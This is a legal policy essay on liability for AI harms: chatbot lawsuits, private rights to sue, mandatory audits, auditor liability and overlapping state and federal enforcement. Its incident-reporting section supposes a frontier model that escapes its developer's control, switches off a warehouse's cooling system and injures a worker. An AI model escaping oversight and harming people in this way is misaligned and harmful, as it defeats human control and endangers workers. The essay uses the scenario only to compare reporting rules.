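Families who sue over chatbots can more easily show an injury. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after an intense relationship with a chatbot, sued its maker, Character.AI. She relied on ordinary claims such as negligence and product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The case settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

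More such lawsuits have followed. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) describes a newer claim in which a mass shooting victim's family alleges that the killer used a chatbot to help plan the attack. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability in California by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

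The companies changed their products while these cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Reporters, legislators and the FTC were pressing both companies at the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

By mid-2026 eight states had laws on companion chatbots, meaning chatbots designed to sustain something like a relationship with the user. Three of these laws matter most here:

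| State | In force from | What a private claimant can recover |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Actual damages |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Actual damages |

The entries for Washington and Oregon follow Alston & Bird's description. California limits its right to people who have suffered an "injury in fact", so it excludes a claimant like Rosenbach, whose son had lost only control over his thumbprint. But California also sets minimum damages per violation, the wording that caused so much trouble in Illinois. Its law requires chatbot companies to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours of continuous use. If a company omits 300 reminders and the child comes to harm, a court will have to decide whether it owes a minimum of $1,000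 or $300,000.

Washington and Oregon forbid companies from using certain manipulative techniques on minors, such as having a chatbot pretend to be distressed when a child tries to log off. A right to actual damages is valuable to parents whose child ends up in hospital, but worth very little to a child who stays up until two in the morning, which is the more common harm and the one the ban most directly addresses.

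A lawsuit against Google over a 13-year-old's use of its chatbot Gemini is an early test of California's law. Bot Mutiny reports that the claim may depend on one of the law's exclusions. The family has school logs of what the girl typed, but the logs include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. Like the applicants suing Workday, the family needs records that the defendant holds.

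Arbitration may matter more for chatbots than for hiring software, because users accept terms of service when they sign up, and those terms can require it. Bot Mutiny mentions a dispute over subscriptions to xAI's chatbot Grok, in which a federal judge refused to order arbitration because the notice of the terms wasn't conspicuous enough. Companies can fix that by making the notice more prominent on the sign-up page.

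### The case against new rights to sue

Goldberg and Hansen argue that private lawyers should sue only for people who have suffered real injuries and leave enforcing AI rules to officials. Goldberg is a managing partner at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies. The paper's examples include lawsuits against Subway over some foot-long sandwiches that measured 11½ inches, and more than 600 cases that one woman filed over hotel websites without intending to stay at the hotels. Companies often settle weak cases like these because a trial would cost more.

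The paper's best argument, which is specific to AI, is that the cause of a model's harmful mistake may lie with the developer, the company using it or the user, and finding out which can take a long investigation. An attorney general can investigate before accusing anyone and can give an honest company time to fix the problem. California's attorney general reported in 2021 that 75% of companies that received a notice under the state's privacy law had then complied.

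That figure covers only companies that officials had noticed. New York City's department received two complaints in two years, so a friendly notice would have reached almost no companies there.

Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study that found BIPA class members received an average of $506, while lawyers received $11.5 million. This compares one person's payment with the lawyers' total for a whole case. If the lawyers took a third of a settlement, the other two-thirds would come to $23 million, enough to pay $506 to about 45,000 people. The lawyers' share may still be too high, but it would not be nearly all of the money.

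The paper says existing law already compensates people whom AI has injured, and it cites the Workday case as one example. That case only partly supports this claim, because Mobley got into court without an AI statute but has spent years trying to prove what the software did to him. The paper's claim that state AI bills with private rights of action have failed is out of date. California enacted its chatbot law in October 2025, and Washington and Oregon followed. Tennessee had already let people sue over AI imitations of their voices, as Stortz, Callen and Love describe in *Litigation Minute*.

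### The civil rights case for them

Civil rights organisations such as the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which supports the AI Civil Rights Act, argue that people who face discrimination can't rely on the government to act for them. Agencies are short of staff, and some administrations don't want to enforce the law. In *Newman v. Piggie Park* (1968), the Supreme Court called a Black customer who sued a segregated restaurant chain a "private attorney general", because a successful claim would protect every other customer too.

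The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) illustrates both problems. In the 2024 fiscal year it received about 88,500 complaints of workplace discrimination and filed 111 lawsuits, about one for every 800 complaints. That year it backed Mobley's case against Workday, but in September 2025, under a new administration, it moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints, the kind best suited to challenging biased software. Mobley's case continued because he had his own right to sue, but cases like his would have stopped if the EEOC alone could enforce discrimination law.

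This is strong evidence for keeping private lawsuits over discrimination, but weaker evidence for the U.S. Senate bill's $15,000 per violation. If the small vendor skipped an audit and its software had scored 100,000 applicants, a court that counted each applicant as one violation could award $1.5 billion against a company with $4 million in yearly revenue. Missing paperwork is much easier to prove than bias, so lawyers would have a powerful reason to look for it and less reason to look for biased software. The standing rule would keep many of the applicants out of federal court, but the possible award would still frighten vendors.

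Supporters could reply that frightening vendors is the purpose, and that an audit is a cheap way to avoid the risk. That reply is fair when the duty is clear, but less so when a company can't easily tell whether the law covers its product, as was the case for many employers in New York.

### Forms in between

Limiting claims to actual damages works better for cases about chatbots than for cases about hiring software. A family whose child has died can prove a large loss, and a lawyer will take the case. An applicant who lost $500 can't use such a right alone, and Workday's arguments show how a company would resist a class action, by saying that each applicant's loss depends on the job, the recruiter and the competition. Tennessee's law on imitated voices also excludes statutory damages, according to Stortz and colleagues, but a singer whose voice was copied can point to lost fees.

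A cap keeps statutory damages while limiting the total. Illinois now allows only one award per person. The federal law on debt collectors goes further and limits a class's statutory damages to $500,000 or 1% of the company's net worth, whichever is less. Under that limit, a class could recover at most $20,000 in statutory damages from a CV-screening vendor worth $2 million, so the vendor could save money by skipping a $50,000 audit. A cap for audit duties should at least exceed the cost of the audit. A cap of ten times that cost would still be far less than $1.5 billion.

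Legislators can also require claimants to go to an agency before suing. Someone suing over job discrimination under the main federal statute must first complain to the EEOC and usually wait up to 180 days for permission, which the agency can't refuse indefinitely. The delay gives officials a chance to take over a good case. Under Stephenson's proposal, an agency could block a lawsuit entirely. That would screen out more weak claims, but it would also have let the EEOC stop disparate impact lawsuits in 2025. A rule that lets an agency join a lawsuit or object to it in court, but leaves the decision to a judge, seems safer.

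California has used a different arrangement for labour law since 2004. Under its Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), an employee reports a violation to the state, which has about two months to investigate. If it doesn't, the employee can sue on the state's behalf for a penalty. Because the claim belongs to the state, an employer can't use an arbitration agreement to eliminate it. The state currently gets 65% of the penalty, and the affected employees share the rest.

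Employers complained for years about PAGA lawsuits over trivial payslip errors, much as companies in Illinois complained about lawsuits over fingerprints. In 2024 California began requiring claimants to have personally suffered the violations they sue over. It also generally capped penalties at 15% of the amount otherwise available for employers that had already taken reasonable steps to comply.

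This model fits a missing audit better than BIPA does, because the breach harms the public more than it harms any one applicant. A penalty of $100 for each of 10,000 applicants would cost the vendor $1 million, with $650,000 going to the state and $35 to each applicant. The lawyers would be paid separately, so small shares wouldn't prevent a case. Federal courts have been reluctant to hear PAGA claims over violations that other employees suffered, so such a law would work mainly in state courts.

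If a frontier developer misses a safety test, applicants and customers may not know, but an employee might. A PAGA-style law could let that employee notify the attorney general and, if the state did nothing, sue for the penalty. A 35% share of Illinois's $1 million maximum would be $350,000. Keeping secrets in a private lawsuit would still be a problem, because the employee's evidence might show how to misuse a model.

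## How audits and lawsuits affect each other

An audit report can determine who wins a lawsuit, so the prospect of a lawsuit affects what companies let auditors examine and what auditors write down. A legislator who adds mandatory audits or private lawsuits to a law therefore changes how well the other works.

### An adverse finding about the hiring software

Suppose that on 1 March the CV-screening vendor's auditor reports the flaw from the earlier example. Women have an impact ratio of 0.6, which would rise to 0.85 with no loss of accuracy if the software ignored gaps in employment. The vendor reads the report and keeps selling the same version.

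Who else learns of this depends on the law. In New York City, each employer that relies on the audit must publish the 0.6 figure but not the auditor's explanation. The AI Civil Rights Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the full evaluation to the FTC and a summary to the public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes two chatbot bills that would let the attorney general share parts of an audit report with public prosecutors, which would not help a family bringing its own lawsuit.

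A woman whom the software rejected in May can demand the full report only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. To reach discovery, she has to persuade a judge that her claim is plausible. The published figure of 0.6 would help her do that.

The vendor could resist by claiming a privilege, which is a right to withhold evidence. *Encouraging Regulated Entities to Comply with Federal Environmental Mandates* (Knight, 2012) discusses the main options for environmental audits. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice, work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, and a "self-critical analysis" privilege would cover a company's candid reviews of itself. According to FindLaw, courts have rarely extended the self-critical privilege to compliance audits. The other two fit a compulsory audit badly, because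 the vendor commissions it to satisfy a statute. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

The vendor can still have its lawyers hire another consultant to run a private practice audit before the official one. This helps if the vendor then fixes the software, but does harm if the vendor uses the results to choose test data that hide the problem.

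Once the applicant has the report, its value depends on her claim:

| What she seeks | What she must generally show | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
| A finding of disparate impact | Unequal results and a less discriminatory alternative | The 0.6, and the option of removing the input |
| Damages for negligence | A lack of reasonable care | The vendor knew of the problem from 1 March |
| Punitive damages | Conscious disregard of other people's rights | The vendor knew and kept selling |

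To prove knowledge, the plaintiff only has to show that the vendor received the warning. To prove that the 0.6 figure is correct, she would probably need the auditor or her own expert to testify. Someone rejected in January, before the report, suffered the same bias but can't use the report to show that the vendor already knew. Prosecutors have also valued environmental audits as evidence of knowledge, and Naymark (1996) reports that they generally opposed an audit privilege because it would make it harder to prove that a company knew about its pollution.

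### A clean report as a defence

Suppose the auditor reports a ratio of 0.92. Good intentions are no defence to a disparate impact claim, so the report helps the vendor only if it measures the disparity the applicant is complaining about. If the employer interviewed only the 20 highest scorers, she could show a ratio of 0.33 among them, as in the earlier example. She would also ask which version of the software the auditor tested.

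A clean report helps a company defend against a negligence claim, because hiring a competent auditor and following the advice suggests that the company was careful. But following common practice doesn't rule out negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not having working radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. Even if every vendor bought a shallow audit, a jury could decide that a reasonable vendor would have bought a more thorough one.

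Using an audit as a defence also carries a risk, because the company will usually have to disclose the working papers behind it. If those papers show that the auditor raised a concern about employment gaps and dropped it after a call from the company, the audit will hurt the defence more than it helps.

### How lawsuits can make audits shallower

Suppose the biased software does $2 million of harm a year for which a court would award damages. It has been on sale for one year and will stay on sale for five more unless someone finds the flaw. A shallow audit misses it. If p is the chance that applicants prove the bias anyway, the vendor expects to pay p × $12 million. A thorough audit finds the flaw and the vendor fixes it, but the report gives last year's applicants, say, a 40% chance of winning their $2 million, so the vendor expects to pay $800,000. Ignoring fees and repairs, the thorough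 audit is cheaper only if

p × $12 million > $0.8 million, or p > 6.7%

Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so p could easily be lower.

If a privilege kept applicants from ever seeing the report, the vendor would expect to pay p × $2 million after a thorough audit, which is always less than the p × $12 million it would expect to pay after a shallow one. Whether the privilege is worthwhile also depends on p. At 5%, the vendor would have bought the shallow audit without the privilege, so last year's applicants lose nothing and future applicants get fairer software. At 10%, the vendor would have bought the thorough audit anyway, so the privilege only cuts last year's applicants' expected compensation from $800,000 to $200,000.

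Legislators can avoid much of this dilemma by specifying how thorough the audit must be. Auditors could still write vague findings, such as "opportunities exist to improve outcomes for some applicants". Requiring specific figures and answers to fixed questions makes vagueness harder, which is one advantage of New York's crude ratio.

### What happened with environmental audits

American states have tried protecting voluntary environmental audits. The brewer Coors studied its own air pollution, found far more than anyone had estimated, and reported it. In 1993 Colorado fined Coors about $1 million, though the company later settled for much less. Businesses argued that nobody would look for problems if reporting them led to fines.

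Oregon passed a privilege law in 1993, and other states followed. By August 2001, five states, including Illinois, had only a privilege, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). Rhode Island had only immunity, which spares a company some or all penalties for violations that it finds, reports and fixes. Other states had both.

Researchers have found little evidence that these laws made companies more open. According to Stoner and Miller (1999) in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, a study by the Conference found that the laws had no effect on how much companies audited themselves or disclosed. Stoner and Miller worked for the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed the laws, but the study came from an association of the legislatures that had passed them.

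*Self-Policing in Environmental Regulation* found that air pollution rose under immunity laws and fell under privilege laws. Regulators also inspected less often in states with privilege laws. States that chose different laws may have differed in other ways, so the privilege result is encouraging but uncertain. The EPA has a policy of reducing fines for companies that report their own violations, and *Big Field, Small Potatoes* found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations under it, often involving paperwork.

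These laws were meant to persuade companies to carry out audits, which a mandate would require anyway. A state privilege would also have gaps, because it doesn't bind federal agencies, as FindLaw notes, and federal courts apply federal privilege rules to federal claims. A woman suing under federal discrimination law could therefore probably get the audit report even if the state had an AI audit privilege.

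A better compromise is to leave the report available and reduce the punishment. The EPA can waive the part of a fine that reflects how serious a violation was but still collect what the company saved by breaking the law. An AI statute could similarly waive statutory damages for bias that an auditor found and the vendor fixed within 60 days, but let applicants recover their actual losses.

### What passing an audit could be worth in court

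A legislature can give a clean audit anything from no legal effect to nearly complete protection:

| Legal effect | What the audited company gains | What the injured person must do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Prove the case as usual |
| Evidence of care | A fact for the jury to weigh | Prove the case, and explain why the audit isn't reassuring |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the company was careful | Produce evidence that it wasn't |
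| Safe harbour | The claim fails | Show that an exception applies, such as intentional harm |

Stronger protection from lawsuits gives companies more reason to volunteer for audits, but also more reason to look for a lenient auditor. If the vendor faces a 30% chance of a $10 million judgment, a complete safe harbour is worth $3 million to it, or 60 times the assumed $50,000 audit fee. The vendor loses that benefit if the auditor fails it.

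### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 began as something close to a safe harbour. Under the March 2025 draft, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves their case. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

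The Reason Foundation paper *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favoured this design because it rewarded companies for acting early and gave developers predictability. Certification was voluntary, so companies needed a reason to seek it. A group of academics and civil society experts also argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than an agency.

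The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) heavily criticised the bill's shield against lawsuits, which would have protected anyone using a certified system as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the developer. Certifiers competing for clients would also have had a reason to lower their standards, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so the shield would matter most when the standards were bad.

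In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, a claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The change left developers with much less protection, because a claimant suing for negligence must produce evidence of carelessness anyway.

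By July 2026 the bill offered no liability protection. The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, restores a little protection by making an audit relevant evidence. Read literally, the clause concerns "the fact that an audit has been performed" rather than its result, so a vendor could cite an audit it failed. The applicant would presumably show the jury the findings in response.

The weaker rule seems right while nobody knows how often AI audits miss serious problems, because it lets a jury discount a poor audit, while a safe harbour would protect the company anyway. Supporters of the original bill can fairly complain, though, that companies now have little legal reason to volunteer for audits.

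### Who can sue the auditor

An auditor's client can sue for breach of contract if the work was careless. Suing is harder for people who didn't hire the auditor, particularly if they lost only money. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that generally only a client can sue a financial auditor for negligence, although people the auditor meant to influence can sue over careless false statements. Under that rule, a job applicant rejected by an audited AI hiring system would struggle to sue the auditor.

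Someone who never hired an auditor has a better chance of suing it successfully over a physical injury than over a financial loss. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. An AI auditor that vouched for a model's safeguards in a public report could face a similar claim from someone the model injured.

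The largest test of a certifier's liability concerns breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with unapproved silicone gel. The German testing group TÜV Rheinland was its certifier, or "notified body", from 1997 to 2010. According to Germany's top civil court, PIP knew when the auditors were coming, switched to the approved gel for their visits and hid the unapproved gel (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020). French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP collapsed.

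Patients then looked for someone who could pay. *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux* explains that PIP's insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud, according to Taylor Wessing (2017). The EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps if there are signs that a product doesn't comply. Schmitt lost her final appeal in June 2017.

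In 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof considered a health insurer's claim for €50,287 in surgery costs for 26 women. It held that patients could not rely on TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had signed it to get its product on the market. But it said patients could in principle sue the certifier for breaking rules meant to protect them, and it sent the case back. German claimants still won no money. A court in Darmstadt dismissed the last German claim in September 2023, according to a company statement carried by EuropaWire (2023). Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

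French judges found warning signs that German claimants had been unable to establish. A surprise visit would have exposed the fraud at PIP, which bought no approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its records but never faked purchases of the approved kind. TÜV's auditors said they had checked the purchasing department, so France's top court, the Cour de cassation (2023), held that the appeal judges could find that the auditors had missed an obvious anomaly.

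The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that judges accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 who couldn't show they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the award at €3,000 each, which comes to about €40 million. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties but overturned the award, because the appeal judges had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it. The case went to a court in Lyon.

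TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too, and its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that French criminal courts agreed. Being deceived doesn't excuse careless checking, though. An AI developer could also behave well only during announced visits, in which case gaps in its routine records might be the auditor's best clue.

Under the French reasoning, an auditor who never checks a record may be safer in court than one who checks it and misses something. Jones Day (2019) notes that an earlier ruling depended on the certifier's own statement that it had checked the raw material records. Listing the records an auditor must check would reduce the advantage of not checking.

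### What liability does to fees and to the supply of auditors

Suppose an auditor of AI hiring systems has a 1% chance per audit of owing $2 million for a careless report. To cover that risk, it would need to raise its fee by about $20,000, from $50,000 to $70,000. That seems a tolerable price for more careful work.

If a frontier auditor charged $4.25 million for an audit that carried a one in 1,000 chance of a $5 billion judgment against it, its expected liability of $5 million would exceed the fee. Insurers would be unlikely to sell $5 billion of cover. The large accounting firms might decline the work because they have the most to lose, while a small firm could accept it knowing that it would go bankrupt long before it paid the full judgment.

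Trade associations that opposed California's AB 1405 still wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A cap on liability can preserve some of that threat. Germany, for example, caps a financial auditor's liability to a listed client for ordinary negligence at €16 million per audit. The EU's AI Act generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, which gives the insurer a reason to examine how they work. For frontier audits, a cap, compulsory insurance and the threat of losing a licence would probably deter carelessness better than unlimited liability that no firm could pay.

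### A bill with both tools

The AI Civil Rights Act would link audits and lawsuits more closely than any law in force, because it would require companies to take reasonable measures against the harms that their evaluations identify. If the vendor received the 0.6 finding and did nothing, an applicant could sue for breach of that duty without arguing about what a careful vendor would have done. The audit would be her evidence, and the minimum award of $15,000 per violation would make the case worth a lawyer's time.

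Combining mandatory audits with private lawsuits also gives vendors more reason to avoid a thorough audit. If a vendor judges its software harmless and uses the bill's exemption, claimants have no independent audit findings to use. The bill gives no safe harbour to vendors that pass an audit, so a weak audit can't shield a vendor from applicants' lawsuits, but vendors also have less reason to pay for more than the minimum.

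Two changes would make audits and lawsuits work better together. Lawmakers could require every vendor of hiring software to get an outside audit, regardless of the vendor's own assessment of its product. They could also apply the $15,000 minimum only to companies that skipped an audit or ignored a finding. Companies that promptly fixed a problem would owe actual losses instead.

### Europe's liability rules

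The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing harm. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. These rules could have covered discrimination in hiring.

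EU member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

The evidence rules in the EU's Product Liability Directive could make audit reports very valuable in lawsuits. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, unless the company can rebut the presumption. A notified body's finding that a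 system failed such a requirement could therefore greatly help a claimant, but a certificate that it passed does not exempt the company from liability.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. A family could use it if a chatbot caused a child's illness, but a rejected job applicant could not. The directive also doesn't list auditors or notified bodies among those liable, so claims against them still depend on national law, as the breast implant claims did.

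The applicant can still rely on European equality law, under which an employer must disprove discrimination once she shows facts that suggest it. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, but that a judge may count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one of those facts. A judge might treat an employer's refusal to disclose an audit of its hiring software the same way.

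## The case against fragmented enforcement

Opponents of state AI laws often object to a "patchwork". They may mean any of three arrangements:

- different rules in different states, as when California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and Illinois gives it 72 hours;
- several public bodies enforcing one rule, as when state attorneys general can sue under a federal act alongside the U.S. attorney general;
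- private claimants suing alongside a public enforcer, as the AI Civil Rights Act would allow.

Differing state rules, multiple enforcers and private lawsuits can each exist without the others. Congress could replace every state's rules with one statute and still let 50 attorneys general enforce it. White Castle faced a possible $17 billion in damages in a private lawsuit over fingerprint scans, under one state's statute. An objection to differing rules may therefore have no force against a second enforcer or private lawsuits.

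The full argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Different legislatures and courts will give companies conflicting instructions.
2. Complying with many sets of rules costs more without making anyone safer.
3. Penalties from several enforcers add up and deter useful work.
4. Small companies suffer most.
5. One body can build up expertise that 50 cannot.
6. So a single enforcer should apply a single set of rules.

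### Conflicting rules and rulings

Two rules strictly conflict only if nobody can obey both. When rules merely differ, a company can usually follow the stricter one. New York City, for example, forbids auditors from guessing an applicant's race when it is missing. If another state required auditors to estimate it, the CV-screening vendor couldn't use one audit for both places, but it could buy a separate audit for each.

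A frontier developer has less room to adapt to different state laws, because it trains one model for the whole country. If one state required models to refuse detailed questions about viruses and another required models to answer them for doctors, the developer might have to build two versions and check where each user was. The California, New York and Illinois laws don't create this conflict, because they don't prescribe how a model must behave. They require plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits.

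Courts can also disagree about what a law means. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied Illinois's new limit on biometric damages to old cases, and state courts may reject that reading. But this dispute concerns one statute in one state, so uniform rules wouldn't have prevented it. Federal appeals courts disagree about federal statutes too, sometimes for years, until the Supreme Court settles the matter. The FRONTIER Act avoids this for emergency orders against a model by sending every challenge to one trial court in Washington, but it has no such rule for ordinary penalty cases.

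### One incident under three state laws

The most quoted figure on cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if federal law overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and CCIA itself chose the assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also measures the effect of removing state laws, not what a company would save if one body enforced the same duties that several enforce now.

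CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The burden on any one company is smaller than those totals suggest, since a law on children's chatbots, for example, does not apply to a vendor of CV-screening software.

For example, suppose that at noon on Monday 6 March 2028, engineers at a frontier developer realise that a model they were using internally has escaped their control, switched off a warehouse's cooling system and injured a worker. Loss of control that causes bodily injury is a "critical safety incident", so the developer must report it in all three states. The table draws on the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and adds the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July 2026.

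| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report due | Within 15 days, by 21 March | Within 72 hours, by noon on 9 March | Within 72 hours, by noon on 9 March | Within 72 hours, by noon on 9 March |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce |
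| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million a day |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regular filing on who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the model is still outside the developer's control and might kill someone, California and Illinois also require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

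The report is short. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and the other states ask for much the same. The developer could write one report by Thursday noon and send it to all three, because a report that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets California's. If the first version takes 60 hours at $500 an hour, and adapting it takes five hours for each further state, three reports cost $35,000, compared with $30,000 for one. Fifty would cost only about $150,000.

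This works because legislators copied one another. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) describes the transparency provisions of the three laws as substantially identical.

Investigations could cost more than the reports, because each attorney general could separately demand the same logs and question the same engineers. Attorneys general could also cooperate, as 50 states and territories did in 2019 when they joined two federal agencies in a settlement with the credit bureau Equifax over a data breach.

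Differing rules could become expensive if they require separate audits. The earlier estimate for a frontier audit was $14.2 million, including preparation. If California and New York added audits that the Illinois audit couldn't satisfy, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend $42.6 million a year on audits, or 8.5% of its revenue. The second and third audits might find little that the first had missed.

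Uniform rules can also be better rules. If thieves copy a developer's model weights but nobody gets hurt, Illinois requires no report, because its definition covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours. A regulator would surely want to know about the theft before someone used the weights.

### Stacked penalties and small companies

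If the developer had a clean record and did not report the warehouse incident to anyone, the three states could together seek $3 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, one federal lawsuit could seek the same amount after three days without a report. How a law counts violations therefore matters more than how many officials can enforce it. Illinois likewise reduced claims under its biometric law by counting violations once per person, without giving one official sole power to enforce the law.

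Penalties stack when a state fines a company and private claimants then sue over the same conduct. Some of this is deliberate, because a fine punishes the company while damages compensate the people it hurt. The complaint is stronger against statutory damages, which can punish the company a second time without compensating any proven loss. Legislators could tell courts to consider earlier penalties for the same violation, but the FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

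The premise about small companies is nearly irrelevant to frontier audits, because the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act require such audits only of developers above a size threshold.

For hiring software the premise is much stronger. On the earlier estimate, a broad audit would cost the small CV-screening vendor about $168,000, including preparation. If four states each required their own version, the vendor would pay $672,000, or 16.8% of its $4 million revenue, while its larger rival would pay about 0.17% of its $400 million revenue. But the extra cost comes from the differences between the states' rules. If four attorneys general enforced the same rule, the vendor could buy one audit and show it to all of them.

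State laws without a size threshold can also burden small developers. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the sponsors of the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, wanted to override AB 2013 partly to spare start-ups and open-source developers. California could also spare them by adding a size threshold to the law.

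### Expertise, and a reason for backup

Bullock makes a good case for building expertise in the federal government. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security, he argues, only the federal government will have the resources and the constitutional role to manage it, and it can't build that expertise in a few months. Federal agencies also have long experience writing detailed rules. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to define "demonstrated competence" for auditors. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complies with the frontier law by publishing what Bullock calls a barebones framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

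New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as thoroughly as the U.S. Department of Commerce could.

Recent events support having a single decision-maker for emergencies. On 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticises the government for improvising with powers that were not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process. The U.S. House text would make emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Two agencies giving contradictory orders about whether a model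 may run would be much worse than two attorneys general suing over a late report.

An agency with the necessary skill can still choose not to act. Bullock himself notes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Banking is a cautionary example. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory mortgages. Lei Ding and colleagues later found that, in states with strict laws, loans from the exempted banks became more likely to default. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress narrowed the regulator's power to override state law.

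A simple calculation shows the value of a backup. Suppose three attorneys general can each enforce a duty, and each independently has a 30% chance of acting on a breach. The chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If three independent enforcers each have a 30% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 66%. If one of them loses interest, the chance falls to 51%, whereas if a single enforcer with a 66% chance of acting loses interest, it falls to zero. Real enforcers aren't fully independent, since one election can replace several of them and they all follow the same news. But the federal employment agency's retreat from disparate impact cases in 2025 showed how quickly one office can change course.

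The draft's sponsors accepted this reasoning. Trahan's office describes their approach as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", so that enforcement doesn't depend on the federal government alone. The draft also separates expertise from enforcement, since the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would supervise the auditors while state attorneys general could still sue. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the center, up from its existing $15 million.

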